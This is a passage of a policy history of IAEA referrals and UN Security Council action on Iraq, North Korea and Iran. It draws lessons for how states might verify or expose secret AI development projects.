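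Twelve days later the Council condemned the attack. All fifteen members voted in favour, including the United States, Israel's closest ally. *Resolution 487 (1981)* described the raid as a serious threat to the entire safeguards system, upheld Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, declared Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards. But it contained no sanctions, which made it easier for the United States to support, and Israel never opened its reactor at Dimona to the agency.

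The resolution's preamble noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq "have been satisfactorily applied to date", but that testimony covered only declared material. After the raid, Iraq worked mainly on enriching uranium in secret, to raise the share of the rare isotope uranium-235 to the level needed for a bomb. Historians still disagree over whether Israel's raid delayed an Iraqi weapon or hastened one by pushing the programme into secrecy. The agency's regular inspections did not detect the secret work, although some of it took place at Tuwaitha, the centre the inspectors visited.

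### What inspectors uncovered in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out the following February. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire by twelve votes to one, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Its *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted under Chapter VII, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It gave Iraq fifteen days to declare what it had. The resolution assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new inspectorate, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which could also choose undeclared sites for the IAEA to visit. Other states could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

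Iraq began by denying that it had anything to declare. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), a chronology that the Director General prepared for member states, traces how the denial fell apart:

- **18 April:** Iraq declared that it had nothing covered by the resolution. After the head of the IAEA's team asked for clarification, it submitted a list of nuclear materials and facilities on 27 April.
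- **14–22 May:** The first inspection mainly checked that list at Tuwaitha, with one short-notice visit to a site at Tarmiya.
- **22 June–4 July:** On the second inspection, Iraqi officials kept the team out of sites at Abu Ghraib and Falluja and removed equipment, although the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. The inspectors photographed what they could.
- **7 July:** Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment programme.
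- **18 July:** The Board of Governors found Iraq in non-compliance and reported it to the Council.

In a UN Security Council debate that summer, a member complained that inspectors at Abu Ghraib had at one point been made to move aside so that heavy moving equipment could enter the site. At Falluja on 28 June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed a convoy of lorries. The cargo included parts for electromagnetic isotope separation, in which powerful magnets bend a beam of electrically charged uranium. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply than the rest, so collectors can catch it separately. The United States had used the method during the Second World War and then largely abandoned it as inefficient, and few foreign analysts expected Iraq to revive it.

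Governments had given the inspectors some intelligence, but it was thin and partly misleading. According to an IAEA account from 1992, inspectors first searched for a programme to build centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iraq was working on centrifuges, but it had put far more work into enriching uranium with magnets. American planners had also missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme. They had listed only two nuclear targets when the bombing began, and inspectors later identified around twenty sites.

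The July referral did not work as the drafters of the Statute had imagined, because the Council had already ordered the inspections that exposed Iraq. Nobody has shown that the ordinary reporting chain would have brought the case to the Council without the war. A single Board resolution condemned Iraq, demanded a remedy and reported the breach to the Council. All five permanent members sponsored it, according to the draft that the IAEA circulated on the day of the vote.

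On 13 September the IAEA made a second finding, which its Director General, Hans Blix, reported to the Council in a statement the agency prepared that autumn. Iraq had secretly made and separated plutonium in facilities that were under safeguards. The amount was measured in grams, but the discovery was more embarrassing than that of the hidden factories because Iraq had deceived the inspectors in buildings they had been checking.

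### What the new inspectors could do

On 15 August the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 707 (1991)*. It condemned Iraq's breach of its safeguards agreement, which the Board had reported four weeks earlier, and demanded full disclosure of all banned weapons programmes. It also spelled out the inspectors' rights. Together with resolution 687, it gave UNSCOM and the IAEA's special Action Team far more power than the agency's ordinary inspectors had.

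| | Ordinary safeguards, 1972 model | Iraq under resolutions 687 and 707 |
|---|---|---|
| **Places** | Agreed points at declared sites; elsewhere with the state's agreement | Any area, building, record or vehicle |
| **Notice** | Usually 24 hours or a week | None |
| **Information** | Mainly the state's own records | State records, foreign intelligence and aerial photographs |
| **Flights** | None | Aircraft and helicopters throughout the country |
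| **What they found** | Measure, seal and report it | Remove it, destroy it or make it harmless |
| **If the state refused** | Consultation, then the Board | The Council, with sanctions already in force |

Iraq tested these rights almost at once. On 6 September it blocked the first UNSCOM team that intended to use helicopters. Later that month IAEA inspectors in Baghdad found many papers about Iraq's attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraqi officials seized some of the papers, and when the inspectors refused to surrender a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it. The team stayed in a car park for four days. Iraq gave way after the Council's president issued a statement threatening enforcement action.

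Blix told the General Assembly in October 1991 that seven IAEA teams had spent more than 2,000 person-days in Iraq. He described secret enrichment programmes in the billion-dollar range and documentary evidence of work on a weapon (UN General Assembly, *Provisional Verbatim Record of the 33rd Meeting*, 1991). He concluded that inspectors need outside information, because nobody can search a whole country blindly. He said they also need an unequivocal right to go anywhere and powerful support when a state denies them that right.

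#### What they found and destroyed

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the IAEA destroyed buildings and equipment at the magnet sites at Tuwaitha, Tarmiya and Sharqat, and at the weapons development and production sites of Al Atheer and Al Qa Qaa. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, later counted sixteen demolished nuclear weapons buildings. In February 1994 the IAEA shipped the last declared weapons-grade nuclear material out of Iraq. It had to recover some of this fuel from under the rubble of a reactor destroyed in the war.

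By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agent (UNSCOM, 1998). It had also destroyed Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory. Iraq had concealed its offensive biological programme for four years before admitting to it in July 1995. UNSCOM had grown more suspicious when foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use.

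The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq, fearing what he would say, handed over large numbers of documents. It also told the IAEA about a crash programme, begun shortly after it invaded Kuwait, to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel that the agency had under safeguards. Regular audits might have revealed that the fuel was missing, but perhaps only when the work was well advanced.

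Inspectors often had to combine several kinds of evidence. To establish that Iraq had worked on VX, an extremely toxic nerve agent, they compared procurement data with chemical samples and site visits, according to the United Nations (2005). In 1998 they also found traces of broken-down VX on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed unilaterally. An AI inspectorate could similarly use purchasing records to look for chips that a state had bought and not declared. Physical traces would be less useful to it, because a deleted model need not leave a comparable residue.

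### Why it worked in 1991

Iraq had just lost a war and accepted the inspections in return for a ceasefire. If it broke the terms, it faced continued sanctions and possibly more bombing. Few states would accept such terms in peacetime, and a country with a leading AI industry would be especially unlikely to.

The permanent members were also unusually united. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet Union had supported the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, and none of the five was protecting Iraq's weapons programmes. They jointly sponsored the Board's finding, voted for resolution 707 and kept up the pressure on Iraq during the car park stand-off. Governments also supplied inspectors with aircraft and intelligence, including flights by an American U-2 reconnaissance plane.

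Even with those advantages, the inspectors needed years. Iraq had promised a full declaration within fifteen days but was still disclosing important facts in the fifth year. In principle, the Council could give inspectors the same powers over a suspected AI project. But if the project were in the United States or China, they would be dealing with an undefeated state that has a veto, and the developers could copy the model to another site while the inspectors argued for access.

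### The Additional Protocol

The agency could not rely on another war to expose the next hidden programme, so its members set out to strengthen ordinary safeguards. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites, and accepted that the agency could use information from governments, including intelligence. North Korea tested these rights within a year.

Other changes needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. According to an IAEA booklet, the reform arose from experience in Iraq and North Korea, which had shown that inspectors must look for undeclared material as well as check what states declare. The IAEA told member states in its *Statement To The Fifty-second Session Of The United Nations General Assembly* that the protocol would give inspections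 "added teeth".

A state under the protocol must declare much more of its nuclear industry to the agency, including uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. An AI equivalent would cover chip factories and suppliers as well as data centres, so that inspectors could compare what one firm had shipped with what another had declared.

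A serious weakness of the protocol is that states may decline it. More than 140 have brought it into force, but a government planning to cheat has a strong reason to stay out. The protocol also gives inspectors far less power than UNSCOM had. They cannot search wherever they like, and they still need the state to let them in.

### From missing weapons to resolution 1441

The unity of 1991 broke down during the decade. China, France and Russia increasingly wanted to ease the sanctions, which were causing great hardship among ordinary Iraqis, while the United States and the United Kingdom insisted on full disarmament. Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998. The inspectors withdrew on 16 December, and American and British forces began bombing that day. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services, which gave some support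 to Iraq's complaints about spies.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. China, France and Russia abstained. Blix, who had left the IAEA in 1997, became head of UNMOVIC. Iraq refused to admit its inspectors for nearly three years.

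When the inspectors left Iraq, the nuclear questions were nearly settled. The IAEA had formed a coherent picture of the old weapons programme and had dismantled the programme, according to a January 2003 IAEA report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But the agency had cautioned in 1998 that some uncertainty was inevitable in a countrywide search meant to prove the absence of things that were easy to hide.

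Inspectors were less certain about Iraq's other weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British government's investigation into the 2003 war, UNSCOM could not confirm that Iraq had destroyed seven of its own Al Hussein missiles, or what had become of all its chemical and biological warheads. UNSCOM also had serious doubts about Iraq's claim to have "obliterated" its biological programme in 1991. Iraq had in fact destroyed most of its hidden weapons that year, but out of the inspectors' sight and without proper records. Iraq could therefore have kept the weapons that were "unaccounted for" or secretly destroyed them. With no inspectors in the country, many governments came to assume that Iraq had kept them.

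After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States pressed the Council to act. On 8 November 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1441 by fifteen votes to none. The resolution declared Iraq in material breach of its obligations and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had thirty days to submit a complete declaration. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, including Saddam's palaces, and interview scientists in private or take them abroad. The resolution warned of "serious consequences" but did not specify who would decide on them. Although all had voted for the resolution, China, France and Russia believed that force would need a further Council decision, while the United States believed that it could act without one.

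Inspectors returned on 27 November. By mid-March UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The one clear violation they found was that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq destroyed about seventy of these missiles under supervision.

### The presentation of 5 February 2003

On 5 February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the Council with his government's evidence for its belief that Iraq was hiding weapons. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and showed satellite photographs and drawings. Many commentators had expected a repeat of Adlai Stevenson's success in 1962, when he showed the Council photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. But most of Powell's pictures were hard to understand without explanation. Inspectors were able to test several of his claims.

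Powell said that Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but acknowledged that experts disagreed. The US Department of Energy, which had the government's main centrifuge specialists, thought that the tubes were for rockets. IAEA inspectors went to the factory where Iraq made 81-millimetre rockets, compared the tubes with the designs, and questioned the staff. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor at the agency, told the Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets.

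His most vivid claim was that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories on lorries and railway wagons. It came largely from an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball. German officials had questioned him, but American intelligence officers had been unable to interview him properly. UNMOVIC inspected vehicles that might fit the description and found mobile food-testing laboratories and other equipment, but no sign of weapons work. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

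Powell also showed satellite images of a munitions depot, where he identified a decontamination vehicle and argued that Iraq had cleared the site of chemical weapons before inspectors arrived. Blix replied on 14 February that Iraq had declared the depot and that inspectors had been there. He said the two images were taken several weeks apart and the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

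A separate claim concerned uranium from Niger. President George W. Bush had told Congress on 28 January, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Powell left this out of his presentation. The day before he spoke, the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters that appeared to record a sale. The agency compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found errors in the letterheads, the format and the signatures. One letter bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office years before its date. On 7 March, a month after the agency received the letters, ElBaradei reported that they were not authentic. Much of the checking had needed only public information.

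Inspectors could disprove particular claims like these, but they could not certify that Iraq had no banned weapons. UNMOVIC had compiled a list of about a hundred unresolved disarmament issues, and Blix suspected that Iraq was still hiding something. He told the Council that the remaining tasks would take months. MEED's *Blix lists disarmament tasks as US moves towards war* lists twelve of these tasks, including accounting for any Scud missiles and any remaining chemical and biological munitions.

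The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain had drafted a further resolution to open the way for force. They abandoned it on 17 March without a vote, because France had said it would veto it and they lacked the nine votes needed to pass it even without a veto. Russia, France and Germany had asked the Council to meet on 19 March to discuss Blix's report, but the inspectors had left by then, and the invasion began the next day.

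### What the search found afterwards

After the invasion the coalition created the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. Its first leader, David Kay, had led the IAEA inspectors in the 1991 car park stand-off. He resigned in January 2004 and told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong". His successor, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, published the group's main report that autumn. It found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1996. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam had hoped to restart some of this work once sanctions ended.

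The inspectors had therefore been much nearer the truth than the intelligence agencies. In October 2003 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the agency had told the Council it had found no evidence of an Iraqi nuclear programme. A retrospective UN review found that monitoring had essentially prevented Iraq from reviving its banned programmes while inspectors were present (United Nations, 2006). Iraq had probably let inspections resume only because American troops were gathering on its border, so the threat of force helped to produce the evidence that undermined the case for war.

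In 1991, intelligence helped the inspectors decide where to look, and they could go and check. Inspectors followed up tips from governments again in 2003. Blix said that June that the tips had led to anything of interest in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. The United States went to war before the inspectors had finished checking.

A secret AI project would probably produce evidence more like Powell's in 2003 than Stevenson's in 1962. Someone would have to visit the site and question the engineers before other states could tell a fabricator like Curveball from a genuine whistleblower.

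The 2003 presentation hurt the credibility of American diplomats for years. Powell called it a blot on his record. In August 2013, when the British government asked Parliament to support military action in Syria, Prime Minister David Cameron conceded that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote. On 17 February 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Council that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. He acknowledged that some people would recall earlier intelligence that had proved false, and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. Russia denied the accusation, and several European governments doubted that an invasion was coming. Russia invaded seven days later. The intelligence was right, but Blinken could not send an inspector to confirm it, and Russia held a veto.

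## North Korea, 1992–2026

The IAEA had only an ordinary safeguards agreement with North Korea, whereas inspectors in Iraq worked under a Chapter VII order that a defeated government had accepted. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found from their own samples that North Korea had given a false account of its plutonium. The Board of Governors referred the country to the Security Council in 1993 and again in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

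### The plutonium that did not match

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union made this a condition of selling it power reactors. The treaty gave it eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but it did not do so until 10 April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and facilities. The list included a working reactor that North Korea had built itself, two much larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" at the Yongbyon nuclear centre. The laboratory was in fact a reprocessing plant, for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel.

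North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said that it had extracted all of it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. By July, the results from samples the inspectors took at the plant did not fit this account. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier plutonium isotopes it contains, so plutonium from a single batch should match both the fuel's recorded history and the waste from the same batch. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium matched neither the declared history of the fuel nor the waste.

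Chemists can also estimate when someone separated plutonium, because one of its isotopes decays at a known rate into americium, which reprocessing removes. The former IAEA official David Fischer writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997) that the agency's analyses showed several reprocessing operations rather than one. But the analyses could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes several kilograms.

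These methods worked because every separation leaves physical traces. AI inspectors might rerun parts of a declared training run to check whether they reproduce the model, but that would not by itself reveal another run the developer had not declared.

### The special inspection

Nuclear waste would help the agency estimate how much plutonium North Korea had made. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two structures of the kind that normally hold such waste. North Korea had left both off its list and disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. In September 1992 it let agency officials briefly visit one site, where they saw a one-storey building under military control. They later received information that the building had another level below ground.

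When the agency asked to return and take samples, North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was using a third party's information. The agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to believe it mattered to safeguards. Its own samples had also cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it had learned about the two sites. The accusation was much stronger because the agency's own findings came first. Had it started with the satellite images, North Korea could have dismissed the whole case as the work of American intelligence. A government that accused another of a secret AI project would face the same objection, and no inspectorate has its own samples to help answer it.

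On 9 February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both sites. The Board backed him on 25 February, declared access "essential and urgent" and told him to report back within a month. On 10 March North Korea put off a decision, citing a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 16 March it refused to receive any inspectors.

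On 1 April, 51 days after Blix's request, the Board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to refer the case to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against, but China had no veto on the Board. The resolution found that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that nuclear material had stayed out of weapons. North Korea's refusal of access was enough to support both findings.

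### Resolution 825 and the Agreed Framework

The Council responded on 11 May 1993 with resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, asked Blix to keep consulting the government, and left open the possibility of further action. The resolution did not find a threat to the peace, invoke Chapter VII or set a deadline. Fischer describes it as a decision "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations. Thirteen members, including Russia, voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained (UN Security Council, 1993).

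The Council did not impose sanctions, partly because China preferred negotiation and could have vetoed them. The United States also chose to negotiate. On 11 June 1993, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend it and to accept normal inspections at the sites it had declared. North Korea then obstructed those inspections, and in December Blix told the Board that they no longer provided any meaningful assurance. The Council appealed to North Korea again in March and May 1994.

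In May North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its working reactor. The IAEA had wanted to examine the fuel as it came out, because the history of the reactor core could have shown whether North Korea had removed fuel earlier to make plutonium. The disorderly unloading made it virtually impossible to reconstruct that history. On 10 June the IAEA Board suspended most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

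On 16 June the United States proposed that the Council impose sanctions in stages. North Korea repeated its warning that sanctions would mean war. That week the former American president Jimmy Carter met the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, in Pyongyang and returned with Kim's offer to freeze the programme. The Council never voted on the proposal, so nobody knows whether China would have vetoed it.

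The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. In return, the United States would arrange for an international consortium to supply two modern power reactors, worth about $4 billion, and would provide fuel oil in the meantime. Both sides would move towards diplomatic relations. At the Council's request, the IAEA stationed inspectors at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

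The agreement postponed the dispute that had brought the case to the Council. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, and Fischer expected the agency to wait at least five years to see the two waste sites. Critics in the United States complained that the agreement rewarded North Korea for stopping something it should never have started. But the freeze could be checked, and the critics offered no credible alternative. The American government had decided to accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as North Korea made no more.

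### The second referral

The arrangement lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea later denied having said so. The consortium stopped delivering fuel oil, and on 22 December North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December.

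In January 2003 North Korea again announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state leaving the treaty must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, with reasons. *NPT Withdrawal*, an article on the episode, explains that this provision was meant to let the Council deal with any withdrawal that might threaten peace. North Korea argued that it had used up all but one day of its notice in 1993. The parties to the treaty never agreed on a response to this argument.

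The Board found North Korea in "further non-compliance" on 12 February and referred it to the Council for the second time. The vote was 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). China, which had voted against the first referral, did not oppose this one.

*North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes several weeks of talks among the permanent members, in which China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement. The Council discussed the matter on 9 April, eight weeks after it was referred to them and one day before most governments considered that North Korea's withdrawal would take effect. The same day, American troops were entering central Baghdad in an invasion that had bitterly divided the Council.

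The United States wanted a formal statement condemning North Korea, but China and Russia blocked it because they feared it would make the crisis worse, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003). The Council's president told reporters that members had expressed concern and would follow developments. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, argued that only direct talks between the United States and North Korea could produce a result. In August 2003 the two countries began the six-party talks in Beijing with China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. At the talks in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees.

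### Sanctions after the first test

In July 2006 North Korea launched a series of ballistic missiles, and the Council unanimously condemned the launches in resolution 1695, without invoking Chapter VII. On 6 October the Council's president warned North Korea not to carry out a nuclear test it had just announced, but North Korea carried it out on 9 October.

The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 on 14 October. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006) reproduces the text and the speeches. The Council found a clear threat to peace, invoked Chapter VII and ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. It banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile technology, and barred other countries from selling it luxury goods. States had to freeze the assets of people and organisations linked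 to the weapons programmes, and refuse entry to individuals listed by the Council or its new sanctions committee.

| What came before the Council | Council's response | Vote | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral, 1 April 1993 | Resolution 825: a request to comply | 13–0, 2 abstentions | 40 days |
| Referral, 12 February 2003 | Spoken "concern" after closed talks | None | 56 days |
| Nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718: binding sanctions | 15–0 | 5 days |

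The first sanctions came 13 years, 6 months and 13 days after the first referral, and 3 years, 8 months and 2 days after the second. The test changed the politics more than the law. China's ambassador said that North Korea had "flagrantly" ignored the common opposition of other countries, and China voted for sanctions that it had resisted for years. China still disliked the provision on cargo inspections, which only called on states to carry them out. The Council cited Article 41, which limited its measures to steps short of force.

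The Council added nine more sanctions resolutions by December 2017, as North Korea carried out five further nuclear tests. The inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007, after a deal in the six-party talks, and confirmed that five facilities had shut down. They left for good on 16 April 2009, when North Korea ended all cooperation, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

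### The Panel of Experts and Russia's veto

With no inspectors in the country, the Council needed another way to learn whether states were obeying its sanctions. In June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, it created a Panel of Experts under resolution 1874. The Secretary-General appointed its eight members. They studied information from governments about possible violations, recommended improvements, and proposed people and companies for sanctions. The Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024.

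The Panel's mandate had to be renewed each year, and for 14 years the Council did this unanimously. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that Russia's ambassador called the Panel biased and the sanctions out of touch with reality.

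Russia had another motive for the veto, because the Panel had begun to report on its purchases of North Korean ammunition and missiles for its war in Ukraine, which breached sanctions Russia had voted for. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". In April, before the mandate ran out, three of the Panel's experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had struck Kharkiv. They concluded that it was North Korean, according to press reports.

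The Panel closed on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions remain binding. They have no expiry date, so Russia cannot end them by itself. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that during the negotiations Russia had asked for the sanctions themselves to need yearly renewal. The United States refused, since any permanent member could then have ended them by vetoing their renewal. If the Council created a body to monitor AI, an annual mandate would give each permanent member the same yearly opportunity to close it.

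### Monitoring from outside the UN

On 16 October 2024, eleven states announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The team needs no Council vote, so neither Russia nor China can close it. By late 2026 it had published three reports.

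The first, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (May 2025), estimates that in 2024 Russian ships carried up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea, which also supplied at least 100 ballistic missiles and sent more than 11,000 troops. Most of these figures come from a single unnamed member government. The report also cites the Open Source Centre, a research group that used public information to estimate shipments of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds over a longer period, although it counted fewer types of ammunition. The evidence for the missiles is firmer because independent investigators found Korean lettering on parts of the wreckage in Ukraine.

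The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Korean IT workers abroad. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* cites its finding that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, after taking $1.2 billion in 2024.

The third, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), came out on 16 September. The Council had ordered states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, mostly in China and Russia, and that they earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Some were making military drones in Russian factories. The team warned 35 governments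 before publication and printed substantive replies, which gave the accused states some chance to respond. The upper estimate of workers is nearly three times the lower one, so the report is much better evidence that the practice continues than of its scale.

North Korea called the report illegal (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, 2026). In late October the eleven states and the European Union issued a joint statement on the findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions. North Korea replied that the sanctions were a "strategic failure" (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

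The team has less standing at the UN than the Panel had. Some Council members seem to feel that it lacks the authority of a body the Council created, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). At that time the Council's sanctions committee had no chair, because members could not agree on how to divide such posts for the year.

Governments worried about a secret AI project could pool their evidence in a similar team without asking the Council. But the North Korea team checks its findings against ten binding resolutions, which the Council adopted while its permanent members still agreed. An AI team would have no such rules to cite, so it would be publishing its members' suspicions.

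### What the referrals achieved

By the simplest measure, the referrals failed, because North Korea built nuclear weapons. In April 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, put its arsenal at "a few dozen" warheads and described very serious advances in the programme. Fischer had noted the problem in 1997. The Council's members promised in January 1992 to take appropriate measures whenever the agency notified them of a violation, but were reluctant to act when it did so fourteen months later.

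That is a fair criticism of the Council, but it is too harsh on the agency. Inspectors detected the false declaration within months of their first visit, and the Board reported the breach promptly. The crisis that followed also delayed the weapons program. North Korea expected to finish the first of its two larger reactors in 1995, and Fischer estimates this reactor could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads. The Agreed Framework stopped that work, and North Korea never completed either reactor. It is hard to say how much credit the referral deserves, because the United States was also threatening sanctions, there was a real danger of war, and North Korea got a generous offer.

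A more favourable reading is that the referrals supplied the legal basis for the later sanctions. Resolution 1718 provides some support for this. Its preamble recalls resolution 825, the Council's answer to the first referral, and its sixth paragraph orders North Korea to comply with the same safeguards agreement that the Board had found it was breaking. The Council also demanded that North Korea return to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

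But the Council did not legally need the referrals. It based its finding of a threat to the peace on the nuclear test, and it could have made that finding about a country that had never signed the treaty. India and Pakistan are a rough comparison. Neither had joined the treaty, and when both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Council unanimously condemned them but imposed no sanctions. They were also larger countries with more powerful friends, so the treaty alone cannot explain the difference in treatment. The referrals probably affected what the Council demanded in 2006 more than its power to demand it. After an AI disaster, the Council could likewise find a threat to the peace within days, but it would have no earlier agreement to enforce and would have to write the rules during the emergency.

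## Iran, 2002–2026

Iran is the only country that the UN Security Council has sanctioned because of a report from the IAEA, with no war or nuclear test beforehand. The Council sanctioned North Korea only after it had tested a bomb, which Iran has never done. The first sanctions on Iran came in December 2006, more than four years after an exile group exposed a secret nuclear plant there. A deal lifted them in 2016, and a clause in the same deal restored them in 2025. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors had lost track of the country's most highly enriched uranium.

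### An exile group's press conference

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the Iranian government, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The council's main member organisation had fought on Iraq's side in the 1980s, and the United States listed both groups as terrorist organisations. The exiles called Natanz a fuel production plant, but in December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published satellite pictures and concluded that the plant was for enriching uranium. American intelligence had probably been watching the site already, and many people suspected that a foreign intelligence service had passed the information to the exiles.

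Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, visited Natanz in February 2003. His inspectors found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant planned to hold about 1,000, next to underground halls meant for more than 50,000.

Building the plant in secret did not by itself break Iran's safeguards agreement. The original rule required a state to submit a new plant's design "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material arrived, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). Iran then accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires the design as soon as a government decides to build. An AI agreement that covered training runs but not the construction of data centres would similarly allow a state to build data centres in secret.

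The inspectors had to look for undeclared material instead. Iran had not reported importing nearly two tonnes of uranium from China in 1991. It also kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building before letting them in to take samples in August 2003. The samples still contained traces of enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. The case against Iran rested on what inspectors found after the exiles' disclosures, mostly at places other than Natanz.

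### Why the report took until 2006

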